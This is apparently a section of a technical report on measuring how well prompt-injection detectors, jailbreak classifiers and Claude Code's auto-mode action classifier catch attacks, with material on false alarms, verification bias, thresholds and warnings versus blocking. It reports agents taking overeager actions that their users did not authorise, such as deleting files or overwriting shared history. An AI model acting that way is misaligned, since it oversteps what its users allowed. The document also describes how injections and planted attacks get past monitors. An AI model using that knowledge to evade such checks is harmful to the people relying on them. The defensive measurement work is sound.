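Anthropic has published such figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop jailbreaks, or prompts designed to make a model reveal information it should withhold, such as how to make chemical weapons. The classifiers screen conversations with users instead of tool outputs, but measuring their error rates on live traffic poses the same problem.

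Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested one version of their classifiers on 5,000 conversations picked at random from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher (rough 95% interval 0.2 to 0.6) than for the same model without classifiers, a net increase of 19 conversations. The researchers treat this increase as a rise in false positives. If some of the 19 users really did want to make weapons, the rise in false positives was smaller. The classifiers' own flag rate may have been above 0.38%, because flagging a conversation that the model would have refused anyway doesn't add to the increase.

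The false positive rate also depended on what the classifiers were trained to block. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. When it used the same method with a different constitution, the rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a redesigned system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries. They compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but that figure was for whole conversations. If a query is a single message and errors are independent, a ten-message conversation has a 0.5% chance of at least one flag at the new rate.

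They also report a production refusal rate of 0.073% for what they call the last-generation system, which has the same two-part design as the 2025 system. Most of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore probably came from differences in thresholds, training, units or traffic rather than from the redesign.

### How many inputs a claim needs

If a detector flags none of 3,000 randomly chosen benign inputs, its FPR is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A detector with an FPR of 0.1% would flag none of them only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). For n inputs with no flags, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so showing that the FPR is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 benign inputs with no flags.

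Estimating the rate takes more data than putting a limit on it. An operator needs about 100 false alarms, and so about 100,000 benign inputs, to measure an FPR of about 0.1% to within a fifth of its value. These numbers hold only if the inputs are independent, so 3,000 copies of "Password updated" count as closer to one input than to 3,000.

Random sampling is impractical for measuring a detector's recall on web pages. At the crawl's rate of 8 injections per million pages, a sample of 3,000 pages has about a 2% chance of containing even one. Finding 100 would require labelling about 12.5 million pages, which would take one person about a century of full-time work at a page a minute. Even then, if the detector had caught 90 of the 100, the 95% interval for its recall would run from about 83% to 94%.

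### Checking only the flags

Most organisations review only what their detector flags. Similarly, doctors seldom order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looks normal. This skews estimates of error rates, a problem called verification bias, for which Begg and Greenes published a standard correction in 1983. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

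Suppose a detector screens a million tool outputs, of which 200 contain attacks, and staff check every flag and nothing else.

| | Attacks | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all checked | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged, none checked | 80 (unknown to staff) | 989,920 (unknown to staff) | 990,000 |

True recall is 60%, but it looks like 100% because all 120 attacks that the staff know about were flagged. The same method gives an FPR of 100% instead of the true 0.99%, because every output known to be benign was also flagged. Few people would believe that FPR, but the incorrect recall figure may well end up in a report.

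Precision, here 1.2%, is the only rate that staff can calculate correctly from the flags. If they check only a sample, they have to draw it at random. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values, including precision, stay unbiased if the decision to check depends only on the test result. An analyst who picks the flags that look most alarming will overestimate precision.

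### Sampling what the detector let through

To correct the bias, staff also label a random sample of unflagged outputs and scale up both samples. If p₁ is the share of attacks in the flagged sample and p₀ the share in the unflagged sample, then

recall = (number flagged × p₁) ÷ (number flagged × p₁ + number unflagged × p₀)

The formula is correct on average for large samples, but when attacks are rare, its result depends almost entirely on whether the sample happens to include a missed attack. Suppose the staff in the example label 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged outputs. There is an 85% chance that the sample contains none of the 80 missed attacks, and the formula then gives a recall of 100%. If the sample contains one, it counts as 495 missed attacks, and the estimate drops to 20%. No sample can give an estimate near the true recall of 60%. A sample with no attacks is compatible with up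 to about 1,485 missed attacks, so the interval for recall should run from 7% to 100%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show the same instability in medicine, where disease is much more common. In their example, 500 people have a scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 with abnormal scans and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find disease in five, which the scan missed. Sensitivity is 91% among the people biopsied, but 57% after correction. If the biopsies had found two missed cases instead of five, the corrected figure would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers also found a published study of a cervical cancer test that had no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have reduced that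 figure to 70%.

Staff can find more of the cases they are looking for by sampling suspicious outputs more heavily, then correct the estimate by giving each one less weight. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, does this every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which picks items with a probability that rises with their views and with a risk score from another model, then divides each item's contribution by that probability. Using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, making the score less accurate widened the uncertainty intervals, but the estimates stayed correct on average.

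In the tool-output example, suppose 60 of the 80 missed attacks are among the 10,000 unflagged outputs with the highest scores. If staff label 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 980,000, they will find about six attacks in the high-scoring group, each representing ten attacks in that group. The estimated recall will usually be about 67%, close to the true 60%. But the sample from the low-scoring group would still be consistent with thousands of missed attacks there. The method works well for attacks the detector nearly caught but poorly for those it scored as harmless, which capable attackers try to write. Ranking the unflagged outputs with a different detector would help if the two detectors make different mistakes.

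### Planting known attacks

An operator can plant attacks in copies of its own tool outputs and count how many the detector flags, which avoids searching live traffic for real attacks. The operator can plant as many as it likes and knows for certain which outputs contain them. Because the attacks are only in the copies, the agent never reads them.

Inserting attacks into the operator's own tool outputs measures recall in those formats, which Liu's experiments suggest can matter more than an attack's wording. It does not measure recall on the attacks that strangers will send, because the operator chooses the mix. The operator should therefore report results by type of attack and by tool, so that other weights can be applied later. The detector should also score each output before the attack is inserted, so that the operator can discount flags caused by the clean text alone.

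Some attacks that look dangerous do nothing, and missing them does little harm. Sharma and colleagues removed such prompts from their collection by keeping only those that drew a harmful answer from a model trained to be helpful but without safety training. On 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, the model blocked 95% with the classifiers and 14% without them. They chose the classifiers' thresholds partly to maximise recall on their jailbreak collection, so the 95% may be somewhat optimistic.

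Planted attacks can also reveal faults outside the detector when sent through the whole live system. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack an early version, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user.

Paid attackers provide a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but their results are difficult to express as recall. Cunningham and colleagues instead count serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the last-generation system (0.019 per thousand) and one in about 198,000 against the redesigned one (0.005 per thousand). The second rate is based on a single vulnerability, and its 95% interval reaches 0.028 per thousand, so the two systems could be equally vulnerable on these counts alone.

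### Many model labels and a few human ones

A language model can label far more outputs than people can, and people can then measure the model's errors on a small sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, combines the two kinds of label. To estimate the share of attacks among N inputs, of which people have labelled a separate sample of n, it takes

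estimate = model's share on the N inputs − (model's share − people's share, on the n inputs)

The term in brackets is the model's average error, which they call the rectifier. A 95% interval extends on each side by

1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors ÷ n + variance of the model's labels ÷ N)

Suppose a model labels 10,000 flags and calls 35% of them attacks. People and the model then both label another 400 flags. The model calls 144 of these attacks and people call 124 attacks, with 28 disagreements. The model overestimates the share of attacks by 20 ÷ 400, or 5 points, so the estimated precision is 30%, give or take 2.7 points. The 400 human labels alone would give 31%, give or take 4.5 points. It would take about 1,100 human labels to match the combined estimate's margin of error.

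The interval is valid even if the model is bad, although it may then be wide. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently confirmed this. The main assumption is that the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the estimate becomes biased if prevalence differs between the two. For example, suppose a model correctly confirms 90% of the flags that are attacks and wrongly confirms 10% of the benign ones. If people labelled flags in a month when half were attacks, the errors cancel out and the correction is zero. In a later month when only 10% of flags are attacks, the model classifies 18% as attacks, and the old correction leaves the estimate at 18%.

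Lee and colleagues prefer the prevalence correction described earlier, which correctly gives 10% here. It assumes that the model's recall and FPR stay constant, so it would fail if the benign flags became harder to classify. The simplest way to meet the assumptions of both methods is to draw the human sample at random from the same weeks of traffic.

Neither method helps much when attacks are very rare. A formula from Lee and colleagues shows that a model with 99% accuracy on both attacks and benign inputs improves on an estimate from human labels alone only if attacks make up between about 1% and 99% of inputs. Below 1%, people would get a more precise estimate by labelling the same number of random inputs and ignoring the model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a refinement called PPI++, which multiplies the model's contribution by a factor chosen to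 reduce the variance of the estimate. If the model is poor, the factor falls towards zero, which limits the harm but means the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

Later work also lets the model's answers guide which inputs people check. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports that its method needed 616 human labels to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of news headlines, compared with 742 for the best alternative. However, 55% of those headlines were misinformation, so the result may not apply to inputs where one in 100,000 is an attack.

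### When the model judge errs more often than the detector

Using a model's labels without human correction is risky when estimating the error rates of a detector with a low FPR. Suppose a detector with 90% recall and an FPR of 0.1% screens a million outputs, 100 of which are attacks. A model judge then labels all million outputs. It labels every attack correctly but mislabels 1% of the benign outputs as attacks. The judge therefore makes about 10,000 mistakes, ten times the detector's 1,000 false alarms, and the detector's estimated error rates depend on which benign outputs the judge mislabels.

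| | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 90% | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| Estimate if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's | 1.0% | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Estimate if the judge repeats all the detector's false alarms | 10.8% | 0% | 100% |

If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the FPR estimate is accurate, because the judge mislabels only about ten of the 1,000 false alarms. If the same security articles and forum posts confuse both models, the judge can confirm every false alarm as an attack, and the estimated FPR falls to zero. The judge's overall error rate can be 1% in both cases, so the operator can't use it to decide which estimate to believe. The recall estimate is far too low in both cases, because the judge wrongly counts roughly 9,000 to 10,000 harmless items as missed attacks, in addition to the ten real ones.

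People can estimate the FPR with little labelling. The detector flags only about 1,090 outputs, so they can label a random sample of a few hundred to estimate how many flags are false. The FPR is that number divided by the number of benign outputs, which is nearly a million whatever the exact prevalence. A judge would save more labour on the unflagged outputs, but its errors there would distort the estimates most.

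Dobi and colleagues found the same problem at Pinterest, which uses a language model to label its daily samples. If 0.1% of views go to forbidden content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the views it flags are false positives. They therefore tune the model's prompt mainly for a low false positive rate (FPR). They recommend correcting the published prevalence once the FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, and they estimate the FPR from human labels on a random subset of the same sample.

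A judge that misses every defect is even harder to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that checked a company's transaction agents and reported no defects in a batch where people had confirmed 23, and no formula can recover that number from a count of zero.

### Setting a threshold on live traffic

An operator can choose a threshold from its own recent outputs instead of using one from a benchmark. To aim for an FPR of 0.1%, it scores 10,000 random outputs and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Because so few scores reach that threshold, the true FPR could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.17%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the FPR is no more than 0.1% should use the fifth-highest score. Someone should also read the few dozen highest-scoring outputs and remove any attacks. Leaving an attack in raises the threshold, which keeps false alarms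 low but reduces recall.

A threshold can carry over fairly well to live traffic if it was set on similar text. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, the two refused 0.073% and 0.038%, which are lower by factors of 1.4 and 2.6. These differences are small compared with those Liu found between prose and tool records, probably because WildChat and Claude.ai both consist of people chatting with an assistant.

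Whether a threshold is still valid depends more on changes to the system than on the threshold's age. A new tool, a new output format or an update to the detector can invalidate it immediately. After any of these changes, the operator should collect new scores before relying on the old rate. When only the detector changes, running the old and new versions on the same outputs separates the effect of the update from any change in traffic.

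### Watching for drift

Each tool's daily flag rate will reveal most sudden changes in the FPR if there are enough flags. With 10,000 outputs a day and a flag rate of 0.1%, the expected number of flags is ten, and chance alone will move the count between about 4 and 17. Dobi and colleagues compare seven-day averages to reduce this noise. By their formula, the weekly rate in this example would have to change by about 47% for a comparison of two weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With a million outputs a day, about 5% would be enough. They call this a best case, because real daily rates also vary with the mix of topics.

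When an alert fires at Pinterest, staff run the model again on the same items, and specialists check the ones that contributed most to the rise. An agent's operator could similarly sort the new flags by tool and read them. A hundred flags on one new kind of calendar entry suggest a format problem, while the same payment instruction in several unrelated emails suggests an attack.

An operator can learn almost nothing about recall from the flag rate. If 8 in a million inputs are attacks and recall drops from 90% to zero, the detector raises only about seven fewer flags per million inputs. The operator has to test recall by planting attacks at regular intervals. Some of these attacks should stay the same each time, so that a change in the result points to a change in the detector or the tools, and others should use newer techniques.

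### What a reported rate must state

Another operator can judge whether an error rate applies to its own system only if the report describes how the rate was obtained. The examples in this table are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | A million outputs from one agent's mailbox, calendar and search tools, scored by version 2.1 of the detector |
| Unit | One tool output, with exact duplicates removed |
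| Threshold and how it was chosen | 0.93, the tenth-highest score among 10,000 outputs from the same tools in August |
| Labels | Two people labelled 300 flags drawn at random, and nobody labelled unflagged outputs |
| Mode | Shadow mode, so every flagged output still reached the agent |
| Dates | 1 to 30 September 2026 |

The mode matters partly because blocking an output hides what the agent would have done with it. Every percentage should be reported with its counts. Recall needs its own entries because it nearly always comes from different inputs than the FPR. In this example, the operator could report an FPR for September's traffic and, separately, recall on 300 attacks it planted in copies of the same outputs.

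## What the rates mean when a detector only warns

On a fixed set of inputs, a detector has the same recall and FPR whether its flags block the input, add a warning or only write a line in a log, but the consequences differ a great deal. A 5% FPR would make a blocking detector unusable for most agents, but it may be tolerable if each flag only adds a warning that the model can disregard.

### Five responses to a flag

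| Mode | What a false alarm costs | What a correct flag buys |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | A missing output or a refused action, then a retry or a failed task | The attack fails, but the agent also loses any useful text in the same output |
| Asking a person | A pause, and some of the person's patience with the next prompt | The attack fails if the person refuses |
| Warning the model | A few more words to process, and sometimes a useful instruction ignored | The attack fails if the model heeds the warning |
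| Warning a person | A message to read while the agent carries on | The person can stop the agent or undo its work, if there is still time |
| Shadow mode | Storage, and the time of anyone who reviews the log | No protection for this input, but evidence about the detector |

Asking a person can be as disruptive as blocking if nobody is there to answer. Liu's count of blocked tasks therefore suits an agent that runs overnight better than one whose user is at the keyboard. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) reports errors from a different kind of classifier, which decides what permissions an agent needs for a task. One withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks and another in 11%. Each of these errors leads to an extra prompt if a user is present, but makes the task fail if a company enforces the classifier's decisions automatically.

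Warning a person after an agent has acted is useful mainly when the action can be undone. One of the systems compared in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval for coding agents, lets every command run and then summarises what it changed. That can work for an edited file, but the user can't take back a password that the agent has already sent to a stranger.

### Heeding and disruption

A blocking detector averts every attack it flags, at least until the attacker tries again. A warning also has to change what the reader does:

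share of attacks averted = recall × chance that the warning is heeded

With 90% recall and 70% heeding, warnings avert 63% of attacks. The cost of false alarms has the same form:

share of benign inputs disrupted = FPR × chance that the warning disrupts benign work

If the FPR is 2% and one false warning in 20 makes the agent drop something it needed, warnings disrupt 0.1% of benign inputs.

Heeding should count only attacks that would have worked without the warning, because many injections fail anyway. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured attack success rates of 41% and 43% against two models that had no defence of their own. Suppose a model would follow 41% of flagged injections if it saw no warning, but follows only 12.3% when it sees one. The warning then stops 70% of the attacks that would have worked, so heeding is 70%.

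The formula assumes that the detector catches attacks that work as often as attacks that fail. If it flags 90% of all attacks but only 60% of those that work, heeding 70% of its warnings averts 42% of the harm, not the 63% the formula gives. *Confidently Wrong* gives some support for the assumption. Attacks that two production detectors missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, and those they caught succeeded 37% to 46%. The pattern might differ for a model that has learned to resist crude injections, since those are also the easiest to detect.

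Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 1% FPR screens a million outputs, 100 of which contain attacks that would work. Blocking every flagged output prevents 90 attacks and disrupts about 10,000 benign outputs. If 70% of correct warnings stop the attack and 5% of false warnings disrupt the model's work, warning prevents 63 attacks and disrupts about 500 benign outputs. Blocking therefore prevents 27 more attacks but disrupts about 9,500 more outputs, or about 350 for each additional attack prevented. An operator should prefer blocking only if a successful attack does more than about 350 times as much damage as a disrupted output. That may well be true for an agent that can make payments, but probably isn't for one that summarises news.

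Because a false warning does less harm than a false block, operators often set a looser threshold for warnings. The detector with bell-curve scores in the theory section had 90% recall and a 2% FPR at its original threshold. Lowering the threshold by one point raises recall to 99% and the FPR to 15%. If warnings are heeded and cause disruption at the same rates as before, warning at the looser threshold averts 69% of attacks and disrupts 0.75% of benign inputs, less than half of the 2% that blocking would disrupt at the original threshold.

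But no threshold can make the share of attacks averted exceed the share of warnings heeded. People may also heed warnings less often as they become more common. If the heeding rate dropped from 70% to 60%, the looser threshold would avert 59% of attacks, fewer than the 63% at the stricter one. A threshold that suits warnings may also be far too loose for stopping an agent. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), a monitor with an alarm budget of zero could halt agents without reducing the benign tasks they completed. At the budget of 0.10 meant for deployment, halting agents caused a much larger loss of completed tasks.

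### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and it originally asked for approval before most of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes auto mode, in which classifiers replace most of the approval prompts. Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. It is a useful case because it combines a detector that warns with one that blocks.

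The first is a prompt-injection probe, which scans files, web pages, shell output and other tool results before the agent reads them. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the agent still receives the content, but the probe adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and keep to what the user asked for.

The second is an action classifier, a language model that checks proposed actions before they run and can block them. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but removes tool outputs and the agent's own explanations. This keeps injected text from reaching the classifier directly, but it also means the classifier can't determine where the agent got a detail such as a job number. The classifier checks shell commands and web fetches but not some other actions, including file reads and edits inside the project folder.

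When an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the classifier can refuse the delegation. When the second agent returns its results, the classifier reviews what that agent did, but a flag only puts a warning in front of the results, because discarding them would throw away finished work.

### What the published rates cover

| Action classifier | False positives, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
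|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The two stages show how the consequence of a flag affects the threshold. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. Its flags only send the action to the second stage for a more careful look, so Anthropic accepted a false positive rate of 8.5%. A flag from the second stage stops the action. That stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

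All these rates, including the 0.4% false-positive rate, belong to the action classifier, not to the probe Claude Code uses to detect injections. Anthropic gives no recall or false-positive rate for that probe, and its later article on auto mode gives none either.

The 0.4% FPR and the 17% miss rate also come from different inputs, so they are not an operating point measured on one stream of actions. The false positives come from ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's own employees. The misses come from 52 overeager actions, in which the agent went beyond what its user had authorised, for instance by deleting something without being asked. An employee refused each of these actions or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. This is a form of the verification bias described earlier.

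A miss rate of 17% is about 9 misses in 52, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% is not a whole number of misses out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The 5.7% on synthetic thefts is more precise, with an interval of about 4% to 7%, but detecting an attempt to send secrets to an outside server is different from detecting an agent that does too much for its own user. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise the agent to overwrite a shared history.

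The 0.4% may not hold elsewhere. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the user is working in. In its configuration guide, Anthropic tells organisations to list their own repositories, storage and domains so that the classifier stops blocking routine internal work. A company that skips this step should expect more false alarms than one that doesn't.

After a false denial, the agent usually has to retry once. It receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. If errors were independent, a session with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false denial, so a system that ended the session at the first flag would wrongly end about a third of such sessions.

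False denials are more disruptive in long sessions. After three denials in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code hands the decision to the user, or ends the process if it is running without one. At an FPR of 0.4%, 20 false denials would take about 5,000 checked actions on average. Three in a row would almost never happen if errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because a retry tends to resemble the action the classifier just denied.

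Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August and updated in October, has newer figures. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks were new to Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the classifier merely learned the examples. But Anthropic published no new FPR with this result, so part of the improvement could come from the classifier blocking more actions overall.

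In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a far higher miss rate, 81%. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, no attack succeeded in any of 72 scenarios, but the scenarios did not cover an attack that The Next Web later reported in *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

The probe and the action classifier together should stop more attacks than either alone. In the earlier invented example, the probe catches 90% of attacks and the model heeds 70% of its warnings, so 37% of attacks that would otherwise work still succeed. If the classifier misses 5.7% of the harmful actions that follow, about 2% (37% × 5.7%) get past both. This assumes that the two make unrelated mistakes. Hiding tool outputs from the classifier helps, because the classifier never sees the wording that fooled the probe. An injection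 disguised as ordinary setup instructions could still pass both, because neither the text nor the resulting command looks out of place. Willison (2026) raises a case of this kind in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on Anthropic's article, and asks for more independent confirmation of the injection results.

### How often people heed warnings

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through about a third of Firefox's warnings about a site's security certificate and 70% of Chrome's, though a harmless mistake by the site's owner can trigger this kind of warning. The share of warnings that users heeded therefore ranged from 30% to 90% depending on the browser and the kind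 of warning, so a figure from one product is a poor guide to another.

Claude Code's permission prompts are a more recent case. Users approved 93% of them according to Anthropic's March post, and 97% according to the August article. Most of the commands were probably harmless and approving those was correct, so the approval rate doesn't measure how often people ignore warnings. Unlike a detector's flags, the prompts in manual mode appear before most commands, safe or dangerous, so a prompt carries almost no information about whether a command is dangerous. In the earlier odds formula, recall and FPR are both close to 100% and R/F is close to 1. By comparison, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work.

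To find out how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for what looked like a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

In the published counts, auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those (5.2%). Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode caught (14.6%), so review by these testers was weaker on the commands that auto mode missed, where a second check would have been most useful.

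Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits warning fatigue, in which people stop reading warnings that are nearly always unnecessary. Selection could explain some of the decline, because testers who approve everything quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own code, although they knew somebody was evaluating them. The study compares recall but not FPRs, and it doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result.

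Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, they could differ because the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other. The tasks may also have differed between modes, since users chose which mode to use.

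Reducing the number of prompts may help more than rewording them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can reach, cut permission prompts by 84%. It also reports that long-standing users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. In effect, they watch the agent instead of reviewing each action beforehand, which works only if they notice a problem in time.

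### How often models heed warnings

No published experiment appears to have measured how often a model heeds a detector's warning when the warning is placed in the model's context. Such an experiment would give the same model the same injections with and without the warning. Most detector studies evaluate only the detector's output. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), for example, evaluates detectors' scores and leaves open how a system should use them.

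*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes the closest experiment. It tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on summarisation tasks that contained an injected tool call, with and without a protective instruction in the prompt. With the instruction, the estimated chance that an attacker would succeed within ten attempts fell only from 99.8% to 99.5%. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance per attempt fell from about 46% to 41%. Each combination of attack and instruction had only 24 samples, with a margin of error of about 20 points, so the experiment can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

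A standing instruction is also a weaker signal than a detector's warning, because it is present whether or not the text contains an attack. A warning from the probe adds new information about a particular output, and larger models may use it better. But many of the models in *BrowseSafe++* followed injections they had flagged in a separate run, so recognising an attack does not guarantee resisting it.

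The test Anthropic commissioned can't show whether warnings are heeded. Even with auto mode off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, which left almost nothing for a warning to prevent. To measure whether warnings are heeded, a test needs attacks that succeed fairly often without them.

The experiment also needs benign inputs. Suppose an experimenter attaches the warning to 500 harmless tool outputs, and the agent completes 96% of the tasks without the warning and 91% with it. The 5-point difference estimates the chance that a false warning disrupts benign work. That chance probably depends on the task. An agent can summarise an article while distrusting it, but an agent following a software project's installation guide has to act on the instructions in the text. A warning that makes it distrust those instructions could stop the work, just as blocking the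 text would.

It is also unknown whether models pay less attention to warnings after seeing many of them, as people seem to. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length, but that rate is for the action classifier, which judges proposed actions and never receives the probe's warnings. The agent would have every earlier warning in its context, including the false ones. An experimenter could test for this effect by varying how many false warnings the agent sees before a real attack.

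Google makes the right kind of comparison for its office software. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes simulated attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs, which the team runs with and without each defence, but it gives no results. The difference between the two runs includes everything that happens after a flag, so it would reflect how often warnings are heeded as well as the detector's recall.

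### What each mode lets an operator measure

Network security has long separated detecting from blocking. An intrusion detection system typically inspects a copy of the traffic, so a false alarm takes up an analyst's time. An intrusion prevention system sits in the traffic's path and can drop it, so the same rule with the same FPR may cut off a customer. Administrators therefore often let only their best-tested rules block traffic and use the noisier ones just for alerts. NIST's 2007 guide describes sensors with a simulation mode, which records what the system would have blocked without blocking it.

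Web application firewalls, which screen requests to a website, offer the same kind of trial. ModSecurity, a widely used open-source firewall, has a DetectionOnly setting that applies the rules and logs matches but never blocks a request. Its recommended configuration starts with this setting to avoid disrupting a site just after installation. The company whose "drop table" triggered an SQL injection rule could have found its orders in such a log and written an exception before the firewall blocked any.

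A log-only trial shows what an agent does with the content a detector flags. If the detector blocks an email, nobody learns whether the agent would have followed the instruction in it. If the detector only logs the flag, the agent reads the email, and a reviewer can see whether it made the requested payment, ignored the request or was never under attack. The reviewer can then report how many flags would have prevented harm, which is more useful than how many matched a definition of an injection.

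When a detector only warns and the agent ignores a flagged injection, the warning may have worked, or the attack may have failed on its own. The operator can estimate the warning's effect by withholding it from a random sample of flagged cases and comparing how often the agent follows the injection with and without it. With real attacks, this leaves some users less protected. Planting attacks in a test account avoids that problem.

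Anthropic argues for inspecting tool outputs as they arrive, because once an injection has steered an agent into sending data out, the log records only a successful, authorised call. The reviewer therefore needs a log that also includes the tool outputs.

Rates from a log-only trial may change once the system starts to block, partly because agents react to denials. Suppose the trial finds an FPR of 0.4% per action. If the agent retries after each denial in blocking mode, and the classifier denies half of those retries, each initial false alarm leads to two denials on average. The operator then sees about eight false denials per 1,000 intended actions instead of four, although the classifier hasn't changed.

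Users also change their behaviour in response to safeguards. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An operator who assumed that users would keep prompts on would have overestimated the protection prompts gave. Blocking can lead to similar workarounds, such as users running a refused command themselves. Those commands then disappear from the detector's traffic, so the measured FPR can fall even though users are no better off.

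When a detector blocks a request, attackers learn that their text was detected, and they can revise it and try again. They don't get this feedback in shadow mode, where the detector only logs what it finds, so recall measured there is likely to be too high for a system that blocks. Attackers can also trigger blocking on purpose. An attacker who forges an innocent company's network address may get a prevention system to cut that company off, and one who plants suspicious text in a shared document may stop an agent from reading it. In shadow mode, these attacks only add entries to the log.

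An operator can keep measuring after the switch by letting a small random share of flagged inputs through. With 2,000 flags a month, letting one in 20 through lets the operator see what the agent does in 100 cases, which is enough to estimate the share of flagged inputs that would have done no harm to within about 10 percentage points. The operator should limit this to tasks in which the agent can't send money or private data, so the estimate will cover only those tasks.
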